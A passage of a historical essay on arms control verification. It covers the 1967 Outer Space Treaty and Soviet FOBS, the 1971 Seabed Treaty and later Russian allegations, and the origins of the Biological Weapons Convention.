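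According to Buono, Kennedy was ready to reject the uninspected ban, but first he asked whether the committee had considered one that each side would verify by monitoring the other with its own national means. Raymond Garthoff, the committee's executive secretary, replied that it had not fully examined a declaratory ban, meaning an exchange of statements of intent without the force of a treaty. Kennedy ordered more study. In a memorandum to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, he wrote that such a ban "might be in our interest" if nothing better was available. He also asked whether the United States had to insist on inspections in every area of disarmament, even where a declaration might serve American purposes.

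### The Joint Chiefs' objections

The administration argued publicly against putting nuclear weapons in orbit before it had settled the question internally. On 5 September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told an audience in South Bend, Indiana, that either superpower could put thermonuclear weapons in orbit, but that doing so was "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future. He said the United States had no programme to do it, and that starting one would be the surest way to encourage a Soviet programme. He added that if the Soviet Union went ahead, the United States would follow.

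The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were less sure that the weapon was useless. They thought orbital systems might soon compete with missiles launched from land and submarines. According to Buono, they objected that a ban would hamper American military programmes in space, set a precedent for arms control without inspections, and give the Soviet Union a "free period" to develop an orbital weapon in secret, without fear that the United States would overtake it.

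The last objection was the strongest, because a ban on deployment leaves research legal, and a closed society can hide research more easily than an open one. If the Soviet Union built a system in secret and then launched it all at once, the United States would need time to catch up. But the United States could reduce this danger without inspections by continuing its own research and building defences, and it did both. In August 1963 Kennedy gave top priority to Program 437, an Air Force system for destroying satellites with nuclear-armed missiles.

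The CIA had a different concern. It expected Soviet negotiators to try to attach a ban on spy satellites to any agreement about bombs.

On 2 October 1962 Kennedy approved the idea of a separate ban. According to the order, a memorandum signed by his aide Carl Kaysen (1962), he had reviewed the Joint Chiefs' comments and a paper in which ACDA's director reported the views of the Committee of Principals, the senior officials who dealt with arms control. He approved the paper's recommendations but asked to be told before anyone put the proposal forward at the UN or elsewhere. This is a more cautious picture than Buono's account, which says that Kennedy "dismissed" the military's considerations in favour of ACDA's recommendations and so suggests that he overruled his advisers.

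The documents show that Kennedy went against the Joint Chiefs, but not against his advisers as a group. Instead of overruling the interagency committee, he sent the question back for study in July and approved a new recommendation in October. The order does not show how far the principals agreed. Kennedy's main contribution seems to have been his question that summer, which made officials consider an option they had not properly examined.

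The first approach to Moscow went badly. On 17 October ACDA's deputy director, Adrian Fisher, raised the ban with Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko and Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who replied that any such ban would have to accompany the removal of American bases from Europe and Asia. Garthoff, who later published a history of the episode, *Banning the Bomb in Outer Space*, also reported that the Soviet side was wary. The timing was bad, since Kennedy had learned the day before that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba.

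### Resolution 1884

The Cuban missile crisis made the American and Soviet governments keener on arms control, and they signed the test ban treaty in the summer of 1963. Mexico had presented a draft treaty against nuclear weapons in space that June, and on 19 September Gromyko told the General Assembly that the Soviet government was ready to ban them.

Soviet objections to spy satellites had also faded. Buono attributes this mainly to the growing usefulness of the Soviet Union's own satellites, and American officials drew the same conclusion at the time. At the Committee of Principals meeting on 8 October 1963, Rusk said that the Soviets seemed to be tacitly accepting reconnaissance and carrying it out themselves. The CIA's representative replied that reconnaissance had been his agency's only problem with the ban.

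The proposal before the committee contained no inspection clause. William Foster, ACDA's director, noted that the Joint Chiefs opposed accepting inspection in this case, though he did not want the United States to lose the right to inspection. A year earlier the Chiefs had complained that a ban would set a precedent for arms control without inspections. The minutes record no reason for their new position, but the most likely one is that inspection would have applied to American launches too.

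Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, suggested that counting satellites could take the place of inspecting them. He said the arrangement depended on the number of objects in orbit staying fairly small, and that there would be reason to worry if 100 to 500 appeared. American tracking stations could count satellites but not see inside them, so a few bombs might go unnoticed among the scientific and communications craft, but a force large enough to threaten the United States would stand out.

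Wiesner's argument also affected the wording of the ban. Defense officials preferred the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" to "nuclear weapons" because it might allow small nuclear weapons in orbit, such as interceptors to shoot down missiles or other satellites. Wiesner objected that once states were allowed to orbit many nuclear-armed defensive satellites, a large number of objects in orbit would no longer be a warning. Rusk told the meeting that if anyone asked whether the phrase covered all nuclear weapons, the United States had to say yes or it "had better not go into the arrangement at all". The representative of the Joint Chiefs agreed.

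Much of the meeting was about how binding the commitment should be. Gromyko wanted something close to a formal agreement. Kennedy was doubtful about anything resembling an executive agreement, which is an international commitment that a president makes without a Senate vote. He thought a General Assembly resolution, which is not legally binding, would avoid trouble with Congress. Rusk described the resolution as the bottom of a ladder of obligations that the two countries might later climb.

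The Americans were accepting an unverified ban for the conditions of the time. They planned to make a statement alongside the resolution that would, according to the Committee of Principals' record of its conclusions, provide "a basis in the public record" for reopening the question of verification later, and for withdrawing if necessary. Fisher said that the United States might need more assurance if technology advanced or if the two sides disarmed substantially. Disarmament mattered because a hidden bomb in orbit, which would have added little to the thousands of warheads on the ground in 1963, could be decisive once most of those warheads were gone.

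The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the negotiations records that the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884 by acclamation on 17 October 1963. The resolution called on states not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space.

Another American planning document of the time shows that the commitment was conditional. In *Planning Implications for National Security of Outer Space in the 1970s*, a government committee proposed that the United States keep such weapons out of space as long as the Soviet Union did, while continuing research on them. If scientists found an orbital weapon that promised to shift the military balance radically in America's favour, the committee said, officials should consider deploying it unless a binding agreement prohibited it. The committee did not foresee such a discovery.

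### Why inspectors may visit the Moon but not orbit

On 7 May 1966 President Lyndon Johnson called for a treaty on the exploration of the Moon and other celestial bodies. Both superpowers were preparing to land people on the Moon, and each had reason to prevent the other from claiming territory or building a base. The United States and the Soviet Union presented drafts in June and agreed on a text by December. The treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967. Johnson called it the most important arms control development since the test ban, and noted that it put the UN's "no bombs in orbit" resolution into treaty form.

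Article IV forbids parties from putting objects carrying nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit around the earth, installing such weapons on celestial bodies, or stationing them in space "in any other manner". A separate paragraph sets a much stricter rule for the Moon and other celestial bodies. Parties may use them only for peaceful purposes and may not build military bases or fortifications, test weapons or conduct military manoeuvres there.

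Article IV leaves many military activities legal. A party may put conventional weapons in orbit, fire a nuclear missile through space on its way to a target, or build an orbital bomb and store it on the ground. It may also use satellites for reconnaissance and military communications. These omissions protected the programmes both governments valued most.

The right to visit installations under Article XII covers only the Moon and other celestial bodies, partly because of how the treaty was drafted. According to the State Department's official history, the original American draft dealt only with celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space, and the United States accepted the wider Soviet scope. The American proposal for open access, which resembled the right to inspect bases under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, was meant for places where people might build something.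 The ban on bombs in orbit came from the 1963 resolution, which had no inspection clause. The negotiators combined the two without extending the right of inspection to orbit.

The more important reason is that the two sides risked little by allowing access to their installations on the Moon. In 1967 only a few robotic probes had landed there, and neither side had military secrets to protect. The two governments still argued about access. The United States wanted installations to be open at all times, while the Soviet Union insisted on reciprocity and advance notice, which the final text requires.

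Orbit was different because the superpowers already had secret satellites there. No country could routinely inspect another's satellite in orbit, so a useful inspection would have had to happen at the launch pad. An inspector at an American pad might have seen a satellite's cameras, and one at a Soviet pad would also have learned about the rockets, which were related in design to Soviet missiles. American officials had ruled out general pre-launch inspections in 1962, and the Soviet Union was at least as protective of its rocket bases.

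Johnson praised the treaty's guarantee of access to all areas and installations of celestial bodies, but nobody had weapons there or planned to put them there.

### The Senate hearings of 1967

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings on the treaty in March and April 1967. Unlike the General Assembly resolution, the treaty would be binding, and senators wanted to know how the United States would detect a Soviet breach.

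Cyrus Vance, by then the deputy secretary of defense, argued that a few undetected weapons in orbit would hardly affect the balance between two countries that already had large nuclear forces. He did not claim that American sensors could find every bomb. To gain a real advantage, however, the Soviet Union would have to orbit a substantial number, and the United States could expect to notice. Wiesner had made this argument in 1963, and Vance presented it in public as a standard for judging a treaty, under which the United States needed to be able to detect only militarily significant violations.

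Vance's argument assumed that a violator would want orbital bombs for a large attack on targets on the ground, which was the threat that worried military planners. It was weaker against a government that might orbit one or two bombs and reveal them during a crisis to frighten its opponent, a propaganda stunt the CIA had thought more likely. This would not change the military balance, but the political shock could be considerable, and the prospect of that shock was one of the reasons Washington had wanted the ban.

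General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, supported the treaty but told the senators that the Chiefs remained concerned about the country's ability to verify the absence of weapons in orbit. The Chiefs had opposed the ban in 1962 but now accepted it. Wheeler urged more work on ways of detecting orbital weapons, and the United States could build better sensors without Soviet consent.

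The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 0 on 25 April 1967, and it entered into force on 10 October. Scholars have disagreed about its value ever since, as Buono describes in *A Celestial Magna Carta*, a later chapter of the same book. The political scientist Everett Dolman sees the treaty as a clever manoeuvre that bought the United States time, and the historian Walter McDougall thought it "all show and no substance" as a way of making space a sanctuary. But the historian Hal Brands credits it with helping to create an atmosphere in which larger arms control agreements became possible.

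Sceptics rightly note that the treaty was easier to accept because few people in either government thought orbital bombs were a good investment. But the weapons did have supporters. The Joint Chiefs tried to keep the option open until October 1963, and some Air Force officers had argued for the weapon since the 1950s. The Soviet Union was also spending heavily on a system that came very close to what the treaty banned.

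### The Soviet fractional orbital bombardment system

A fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS, launches a warhead into low orbit and brings it down before it completes one orbit. Soviet engineers began the first of three FOBS projects in March 1961. In 1965 their government cancelled two of them in favour of the third, the R-36-O missile, which it tested successfully on 25 January 1967, two days before Dobrynin signed the Outer Space Treaty.

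Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, described the weapon to reporters that November, less than four weeks after the treaty entered into force. The transcript, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967), shows what a government can learn about a suspected violation without inspectors. McNamara explained that an ordinary intercontinental missile rises to about 800 miles, where distant radars can detect it. A FOBS vehicle would fly at about 100 miles and, on some paths, pass below the early-warning radar beams. It could also approach from the south, where the United States had no comparable radar line. Its target would remain unknown until a braking rocket fired about three minutes and 500 miles from impact, and its flight could be up to ten minutes shorter than a missile's.

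To gain this surprise, the attacker would give up accuracy and payload. McNamara estimated the warhead at one to three megatons, far less than the same large rocket could carry on a normal missile flight. The weapon would not be accurate enough to destroy American missiles in their silos. The obvious targets were the roughly 40 bases of the Strategic Air Command, whose bombers needed warning time to take off. McNamara said the United States had anticipated the problem and was already bringing into service over-the-horizon radars that could restore about fifteen minutes' warning.

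McNamara admitted that he could not be certain what the Soviet tests were for. They might have been part of a programme for returning spacecraft to earth, but he thought a weapon more likely. American sensors had tracked the flights closely enough to estimate how accurate a weapon would be, but not to confirm that the Soviets were testing one.

A reporter asked whether the Soviet Union could leave such a weapon circling the earth for several orbits before bringing it down. McNamara replied that it could, but that this would expose the weapon to attack, give extra warning, and be "a violation of an agreement they've entered into". When another reporter suggested that the Soviet Union might disguise a bomb as an ordinary satellite, he answered that a single bomb would be of no value to them because an attack on 40 bomber bases would require a very large number of warheads.

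American officials did not call FOBS itself a violation. As far as they knew, the test vehicles carried no nuclear warheads, and Article IV bans only objects that do. They also argued that a warhead that came down before completing a full orbit had followed an unusual missile path, and the treaty does not ban missiles.

The second argument is open to challenge. A FOBS vehicle reaches orbital speed and would keep circling the Earth if its braking rocket failed. Physically, it is in orbit from the moment its engine shuts down, whatever its owner intends. A lawyer could reasonably argue that launching one with a live warhead would "place in orbit" an object carrying a nuclear weapon. But a state would do this only at the start of a nuclear war, when a breach of the Outer Space Treaty would hardly matter. In peacetime, the argument about tests without warheads was enough to make the programme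 legal.

The administration also had little to gain from an accusation. It had just persuaded the Senate to approve the treaty, it thought FOBS inferior to ordinary missiles, and it had a radar to counter the weapon. Reporters told McNamara that Senator Henry Jackson believed FOBS would confound American defences and come in "by the back door". But Jackson was alarmed by the military threat, and inspectors would not have resolved that concern. Even if the two governments had known exactly what the missile was, they could still have disagreed about whether Article IV covered it.

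The Soviet Union deployed 18 FOBS launchers from 1969 and retired the system in the early 1980s. Buono finds that the Soviets never put a FOBS warhead in orbit. American and Soviet negotiators addressed the loophole in later agreements. SALT II banned fractional orbital missiles but never entered into force. The 1991 START treaty contained a similar ban, which lapsed when the treaty expired in 2009. In 2021 China reportedly tested a vehicle that flew partly around the earth before gliding towards its target, and no treaty in force specifically prohibited it.

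### The alleged Russian nuclear anti-satellite weapon

For more than fifty years after 1967, no government publicly produced serious evidence that another had put a nuclear weapon in orbit. In February 2024 the White House announced that Russia was developing a space-based weapon to attack satellites. A spokesman, John Kirby, said Russia had not deployed the weapon but would violate the Outer Space Treaty if it did. In April the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said publicly that the United States believed Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear device.

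The United States had demonstrated what such a weapon could do on 9 July 1962, when it exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 248 miles above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. According to Buono, the explosion released electrons that became trapped in the earth's magnetic field, and satellites passing through them lost power as their solar cells failed. The radiation damaged at least six satellites, including the communications satellite Telstar and Britain's first satellite, Ariel 1. Only a few dozen satellites were working in orbit then, compared with thousands today, many of them at low altitudes where a similar explosion would do the most harm.

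The ban was acceptable in the 1960s because Wiesner, Vance and McNamara all assumed that orbital bombs would attack targets on the ground, so a state would need a large and visible number. A nuclear weapon meant to attack satellites might need only one warhead. It could look like any other spacecraft in orbit, so counting objects would not reveal it. The argument that a few undetected bombs do not matter therefore fails for such a weapon, although the treaty's text covers it.

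American officials connected the programme to Cosmos-2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022, shortly before it invaded Ukraine. Russia said the satellite was testing electronics under high radiation. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, said in May 2024 that the satellite's orbit lay in a region no other spacecraft used, and that the radiation there was not high enough for the accelerated tests Russia described. No American official claimed that the satellite carried a nuclear weapon. President Vladimir Putin had said in February 2024 that Russia opposed placing nuclear weapons in space.

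Even if the American account is correct, Russia has not necessarily broken the treaty. Article IV bans deployment, so a party may develop a nuclear anti-satellite weapon on the ground and test its components in orbit without a warhead. The legal position is much the same as with FOBS, but this time the United States publicly accused Russia before a breach had occurred.

On 24 April 2024 the United States and Japan put a draft resolution to the UN Security Council. It would have reaffirmed the duty not to place nuclear weapons in orbit and urged states not to develop such weapons for use there, which goes further than the treaty. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it. The American ambassador asked why Russia would block a rule it claimed to follow. The Russian ambassador called the vote a political trick and said that the resolution should ban all weapons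 in space. An amendment to that effect had failed shortly before, with seven votes for, seven against and one abstention. A similar Russian resolution failed by the same margin in May.

The veto is some evidence that Russia was planning a breach, but not proof. Russia and China had supported a wider ban on space weapons for years, and the United States had opposed it partly because nobody had offered a good way to verify compliance. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution similar to the one Russia had vetoed.

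In April 2025, companies that track satellites reported that Cosmos-2553 appeared to have been spinning out of control, which may mean it had stopped working. The wider dispute appears unresolved in 2026. There is no public proof that Russia has placed a nuclear weapon in orbit, and outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind the American accusation.

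## The 1971 Seabed Treaty

The Seabed Treaty banned nuclear weapons from the ocean floor before anyone had put them there, as the Outer Space Treaty had done for orbit four years earlier. In a March 1969 message, President Nixon said that such an agreement, like the treaties on Antarctica and outer space, would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start", according to Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)*. The treaty opened for signature in February 1971 and entered into force in May 1972.

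The superpowers partly swapped their usual positions in the negotiations. The Soviet Union proposed a much wider ban, with a right to visit installations, while the American military wanted no inspection clause.

### What the treaty bans and what it leaves alone

Article I, in NTI's *Seabed Treaty Text* (1971), forbids parties to "emplant or emplace" nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on or under the seabed beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone. It also forbids structures and launching installations specifically designed to store, test or use such weapons. An empty missile silo on the deep seabed would therefore breach the treaty. The Outer Space Treaty, by contrast, had not ruled out the Soviet FOBS tests.

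Inside the twelve-mile zone, a coastal state may install its own nuclear weapons on the seabed. An ally may also do so beneath that state's territorial waters, presumably with its consent.

The treaty's most important omission is the missile submarine. At a meeting of the Committee of Principals in May 1968, Secretary of State Rusk had said that a submarine at a fixed anchorage would be "in trouble" under an early American proposal. The American delegate James Leonard removed that doubt in October 1969, when he told the disarmament committee in Geneva that submarines counted as ships and could anchor or rest on the bottom without violating the treaty. By then both superpowers had nuclear missiles at sea, and they could keep them there as long as the launchers were vessels rather than installations fixed to the seabed.

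### The Soviet and American drafts of 1969

The two governments started far apart.

| | Soviet draft, March 1969 | American draft, May 1969 | Treaty, 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | All military use of the seabed | Fixed weapons of mass destruction and their fixed launching platforms | Weapons of mass destruction and facilities specifically designed for them |
| Exempt coastal zone | 12 miles | 3 miles | 12 miles, mainly for the coastal state |
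| Checking | Access to installations, on a reciprocal basis | Observation only | Observation, consultation, inspection by agreement, Security Council |

Sweden's delegate said that the vast majority of delegations on the Geneva committee had favoured the Soviet proposal for complete demilitarisation of the seabed. The proposal failed because the United States was already using the seabed for military purposes. The Arms Control Association notes that Washington considered submarine systems and other technologies vital to American defence. One of these was SOSUS, a network of underwater microphones that tracked Soviet submarines. The Joint Chiefs estimated that the Soviet Union had little or nothing on the seabed, so it would have given up much less.

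On 19 August 1969 the Soviet government presented a new draft that covered only weapons of mass destruction. Gerard Smith, the new director of ACDA, urged a quick and positive reply. In *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers*, Smith (1969) wrote that Moscow had given up a strong propaganda advantage and might take it back if Washington hesitated. He also thought the Geneva committee, which the superpowers controlled, needed a success, or the many UN members it excluded might challenge it. In March Smith had called the seabed the only item on the committee's agenda that appeared negotiable, so part of its appeal was that the two sides could agree on it.

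The United States gave way and accepted a twelve-mile coastal zone. The Pentagon had wanted three miles because of separate talks on the law of the sea. American negotiators there were offering to accept twelve-mile territorial waters in exchange for free passage through straits, and the Pentagon did not want to concede the number early. The State Department's legal adviser thought a limit in an arms treaty would not prejudice those talks. The text also dropped the word "fixed", which made it harder to argue that a missile carrier crawling along the seabed was exempt. The two governments presented a joint draft on 7 October.

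### Why the Joint Chiefs wanted no inspectors

The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any seabed treaty. In a memorandum of 22 April 1969 they argued that scientists knew too little about the deep ocean for anyone to foresee what the United States would be giving up, and that the country might one day need missiles there. They also thought a ban would favour the Soviet Union, which had more land for missile bases and poorer access to the oceans, and that American intelligence could not ensure compliance.

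The Chiefs asked that any treaty contain no inspection article, even though that last objection might seem to call for inspectors. Ware (1969), in *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*, acknowledged that this request reversed the Pentagon's long-held view that every arms control agreement should provide for inspection.

The Chiefs reasoned that the hard part would be finding a suspicious object in the ocean, and that a right to inspect would not help with the search. Once American forces had found something, international law already let them photograph it, X-ray it and measure its emissions. An inspection article would add only the right to take it apart. But it would again raise the transparency-security trade-off, because the United States had more military and commercial installations on the seabed than any other country and might come under pressure to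 reveal where they were and what they did.

The Chiefs added that if the United States did discover a Soviet weapon, it could leave the treaty without exposing its source of intelligence. This was optimistic, because the final text requires a withdrawing state to explain the "extraordinary events" that made it leave, and other governments would have wanted more than a vague accusation.

In *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin*, the two National Security Council aides advised Henry Kissinger that none of the disputes between the Chiefs and ACDA was of overriding importance. But they thought it would be diplomatically embarrassing to be "asking for less inspection than the Russians are prepared to accept". In their draft of May 1969, the Americans settled on a right to observe. The State Department explained to its diplomats in *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to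 the Mission in Geneva* (Office of the Historian, 1969) that entering an installation at great depth would be hazardous and might require equipment built for that one installation. The Soviets dropped their request for access in their August draft.

### Coastal states and Article III

The joint draft gave every party a "right to verify", but most parties could not have used it. According to FAS, smaller states doubted their ability to check for violations, and coastal states worried about their rights. Foreign navies might claim to be verifying the treaty while surveying a continental shelf whose oil and minerals belonged to the coastal state. India's delegate asked how anyone could exercise the right if a nuclear power did not have to disclose its activities or let others into its installations.

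Canada's delegate, George Ignatieff, answered the joint draft with a detailed working paper. He wanted a procedure for cases where consultation failed, including access to the suspicious installation as a last resort. Under his proposal, states without deep-sea technology could ask another party or the UN Secretary-General for help, and coastal states would receive notice before any verification on their continental shelves.

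Leonard replied that a right to enter installations was "both impractical and unnecessary". The pressure at such depths made entry dangerous. He also argued that a missile site large enough to matter would need so much equipment, engineering and shipping that other maritime countries would notice it. Britain's Lord Chalfont added that no government would leave nuclear weapons on the seabed without guards, maintenance and a system of command. These arguments were good for a missile base but less convincing for a single nuclear mine.

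The superpowers made further concessions the following spring. According to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 55038 From the Department of State* (1970), Moscow accepted almost all of Washington's proposed changes, which drew on papers from Argentina, Canada and Mexico. To see how the resulting Article III works, suppose that Canada found an unfamiliar structure thirty miles off its coast and knew that it was Soviet.

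1. Canada could approach the structure and observe it, provided that it did not interfere with the work there. It could not go inside.
2. If it still had reasonable doubts, the two governments would have to consult.
3. If the doubts persisted, Canada would have to notify every party to the treaty. The states concerned would then have to cooperate on whatever further procedures they could agree on, possibly including an inspection. Other states in the region could take part, as could any party that asked, and Canada would circulate a report at the end.
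4. If a serious question remained, Canada could take it to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union could therefore block both an inspection and any action by the Security Council, but if it hid its ownership of a seabed installation, it would lose the power to refuse an inspection. Both superpowers also stated that a country could skip the earlier steps and go straight to the Council, a point that had concerned Egypt.

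Smaller states obtained much of what they had asked for on participation. A party may verify with another party's help, or through "appropriate international procedures" within the UN, a phrase the superpowers had still left out in April 1970. Verifiers must respect coastal states' rights over their continental shelves. But the treaty does not guarantee access to a suspicious installation, give the Secretary-General a role or provide a right to advance notice of observation. Nigeria's delegate complained that during the talks Canada had weakened its own proposals on inspection of the continental shelf.

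### Seabed missiles on the drawing board

Critics have charged that the treaty banned a weapon nobody wanted. The Office of the Historian's *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals*, from May 1968, is the best evidence on American thinking. General Wheeler listed four ideas that the Pentagon was considering, none of which was in its five-year programme. One was a submarine carrying intercontinental missiles. "Turtle" was a vehicle that would crawl or sit on the bottom, and "Sinbad" was a three-part submersible whose middle section would stay in place while the ends provided transport. "Rocksite" consisted of tunnels for missiles in capsules.

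Wheeler wanted to keep the option because he thought that in twenty years, better Soviet weapons might make the seabed a desirable place for American missiles. Paul Nitze, the deputy secretary of defense, pointed out that the United States had better access to the sea than the Soviet Union did and so had more to lose from a ban.

The civilians were skeptical of seabed weapons. Edward Wenk, who advised the government on marine affairs, said that one small experimental research submarine had cost $60 million and that a seabed weapons system would cost far more. Donald Hornig, the president's science adviser, worried about theft and accidental triggering. Rusk thought deploying them would be "a futile exercise and very expensive". He said Soviet seabed missiles would be aimed at American cities, and putting American missiles on the ocean floor would not draw that fire away from the cities.

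An American military study, described in Origo's Hungarian news report *A tenger mélyén lapulhat Moszkva legújabb szuperfegyvere* (2026), assessed seabed missile launchers more favorably. According to the study, they would last a long time, cost little and face little risk of destruction by an enemy. But sending the missiles data, or testing whether they still worked, would be difficult without revealing their position.

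Soviet military thinking is much less well documented. Origo reports that both Soviet and American planners designed seabed launch sites during the Cold War, and that neither country put them into service. This shows some Soviet interest in the idea, but not how seriously the Soviet armed forces took it.

The charge is therefore mostly right about the United States. It gave up no weapon that it had decided to build, though the Joint Chiefs fought to keep the option open. The submarine was the most successful of the four items on Wheeler's list, as it developed into the Trident programme, which the treaty does not restrict.

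Nitze also objected in 1968 that the deep ocean would be far harder to verify than mobile land-based missiles. The United States planned to leave those missiles out of its proposed talks on a missile freeze because they were hard to verify. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, expected to detect a large deployment but not necessarily one or a few weapons. Rusk remarked that this sounded like the Outer Space Treaty. His comparison is a fairly good answer to Nitze on the strategic balance, since a few hidden missiles would have added little to the submarine fleets. It is not an answer to Wenk's suggestion that a country with a small arsenal, such as China, might lay crude nuclear mines. Nitze himself dismissed that danger, arguing that countries rarely lay mines in peacetime and that the treaty would not stop them in wartime.

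### Review conferences and the compliance record

The parties reviewed the treaty in Geneva in June 1977. They noted with satisfaction that nobody had needed to use Article III's procedures for consultation, inspection or complaint. The American delegate said that he had no evidence of any violation, but that the procedures' effectiveness had not been tested in practice.

Commenting on the treaty's clean record, the Dutch delegate acknowledged that his country, and presumably most of the others in the room, could not detect a violation and depended on the great powers for information. He found this acceptable for such a limited treaty but not for more ambitious ones. Japan suggested a body of experts to establish the facts before a dispute reached the Security Council. Canada liked the idea but did not propose an amendment. It also warned against copying Article III into agreements of a different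 kind. The conference concluded that parties could already set up expert groups by agreement.

Several delegations also complained that the superpowers had neglected their promise to negotiate further limits on the seabed arms race. Romania and the Netherlands wanted information about new deep-sea technology, but the conference had not received any. The United States replied that an arms race there was unlikely and that separate negotiations were not justified.

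UNODA reports that the parties met again in September 1983 and lists papers from a third review conference in 1989. No party is publicly known to have invoked Article III's complaint procedures since the first review.

### The reported Russian Skif missile

In May 2026 the German public broadcasters WDR and NDR reported that Russia might be developing nuclear missiles to launch from the seabed. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s secret “Skythen” project would station nuclear missiles on seabed* identifies the missile as the Skif, a modified version of the Sineva, which Russian submarines carry. Western intelligence services had been watching the Zvezdochka, a ship based at Severodvinsk on the White Sea that can handle heavy equipment in icy waters.

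The Insider's *Разведка НАТО заподозрила Россию в разработке подводных ядерных ракет* reports that intelligence sources described missiles in silos or containers several hundred metres underwater, which Russia could launch by remote control. The first tests reportedly took place several years ago. NATO and the Russian defence ministry declined to comment. Viktor Bondarev, a former commander of Russia's aerospace forces, had told Russian media in 2017 that Skif missiles hidden on the seabed were already in the arsenal. Helge Adrians, a naval officer at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, said such missiles could reduce Russia's dependence on expensive submarines. But he also listed serious obstacles, including currents, silt, power supply and communications. These would probably prevent large-scale use, according to Antena 3's *Putin ar pregăti amplasarea de rachete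 nucleare pe fundul mării*.

This does not publicly prove a deployment, and even a confirmed one might be legal. The treaty allows Russia to put nuclear missiles on the seabed within twelve miles of its own coast. The exempt zone could extend much further from the shoreline, because the Soviet Union claimed the White Sea as internal waters, a claim that already concerned American diplomats in 1969. If the claim is valid, the twelve miles start at the mouth of the White Sea, and the sea's entire floor is exempt. Article III would not help other governments find out what was there, since the right to observe begins only where the exempt zone ends.

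## The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention restricts its parties more than the treaties on orbit and the seabed do. They may not develop or hold germ weapons even inside their own borders, where foreign ships and tracking stations cannot detect them. When the convention entered into force in March 1975, the Soviet Union, one of the three governments that keep the treaty's official records, was already expanding what became the largest biological weapons programme in history.

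### Why the United States gave up its programme

The United States had worked on germ warfare since the Second World War. By 1969 it had laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, and weapons designed to spread anthrax, tularemia (rabbit fever) and other diseases. The program came under review mostly because of public anger about chemical weapons. Thousands of sheep had died in Utah in March 1968 near an Army site that tested nerve agents, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was drawing criticism abroad. In the spring of 1969 Melvin Laird, the new defense secretary, asked for a review of both chemical and biological weapons.

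Officials found biological weapons much easier to give up. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, and wind and sunlight affect how many people they reach, so no commander could count on them in battle. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Germs are also cheap, and a poorer state that copied the American work might one day threaten American cities. Meselson, who knew Kissinger from Harvard, pressed this argument on him. Among the main agencies, only the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive capability.

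Biological weapons had worked in trials over the Pacific in the 1960s. Aircraft released live agents upwind of barges carrying caged monkeys, and the clouds infected animals many miles away. The weapons were a poor choice against an army but might have devastated a population, which the United States could already do with nuclear weapons.

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and confine itself to defensive research, such as work on vaccines. He hoped the example would contribute to "an atmosphere of peace and understanding" (quoted in *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on Zanders's disarmament blog, The Trench). In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins (poisons that living things produce). The Army had finished destroying its stocks by 1973.

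Nixon had already given up American biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. A treaty banning them would require little more of the United States, and his decision made verification seem less important. Fred Iklé, the director of ACDA, told the Senate in 1974 that verification mattered less because the weapons were of doubtful military use. Vance had made a similar argument about orbital bombs in 1967, but a germ weapons factory is much easier to hide than a fleet of satellites.

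### Britain's draft and the lost investigations

Diplomats had usually discussed chemical and biological weapons together. In August 1968 Fred Mulley, a British Foreign Office minister, proposed that the disarmament committee in Geneva deal with biological weapons first.

Britain, which had abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s, wanted to go beyond the Geneva Protocol's ban on use. It thought a wider ban on chemical weapons would take too long, because armies had used gas in war and several governments kept stocks of it as a deterrent. Few armed forces valued biological weapons as highly. British officials accepted that nobody could verify a biological ban in the usual sense, since ordinary laboratories grow the same organisms. They thought the risk was tolerable and that insisting on verification would mean no treaty.

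Under the draft convention that Britain presented in July 1969, a country that believed an enemy had attacked it with germs could complain to the UN Secretary-General and ask for an inquiry. The results would go to the Security Council. In an accompanying resolution, the Council would have asked the Secretary-General in advance to be ready to investigate such complaints without delay, so a permanent member could not have vetoed an inquiry after an attack.

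Under the British draft, complaints about secret production would have gone to the Security Council, where a veto was possible. Complaints about an attack were treated differently because the victim can let investigators examine patients and soil on its own territory, while a suspected factory is on the territory of the accused. The draft also prohibited research aimed at producing the weapons, a clause missing from the final treaty.

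The Soviet Union at first opposed treating biological weapons separately, and in September 1969 it proposed a treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. In March 1971 it reversed its position and presented a draft covering only biological weapons and toxins. The draft did not ban use. Soviet diplomats argued that the Geneva Protocol already banned it and that repeating the ban might weaken the Protocol. Because the Secretary-General's investigations were for cases of use, the draft left them out too.

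American and Soviet negotiators agreed on a text that followed this approach, and their governments presented identical drafts in August 1971. Every complaint of a breach would now go to the Security Council. Britain regretted the change but did not delay the treaty, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972. France refused to sign because the treaty lacked verification. France banned biological weapons under its own law that year and joined the convention in 1984.

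The investigations Britain had proposed would probably not have exposed the Soviet programme, because they applied only to attacks. They could have helped in the 1980s, when the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Asia and the UN had to improvise the Secretary-General's mechanism.

### Articles I, IV, V and VI

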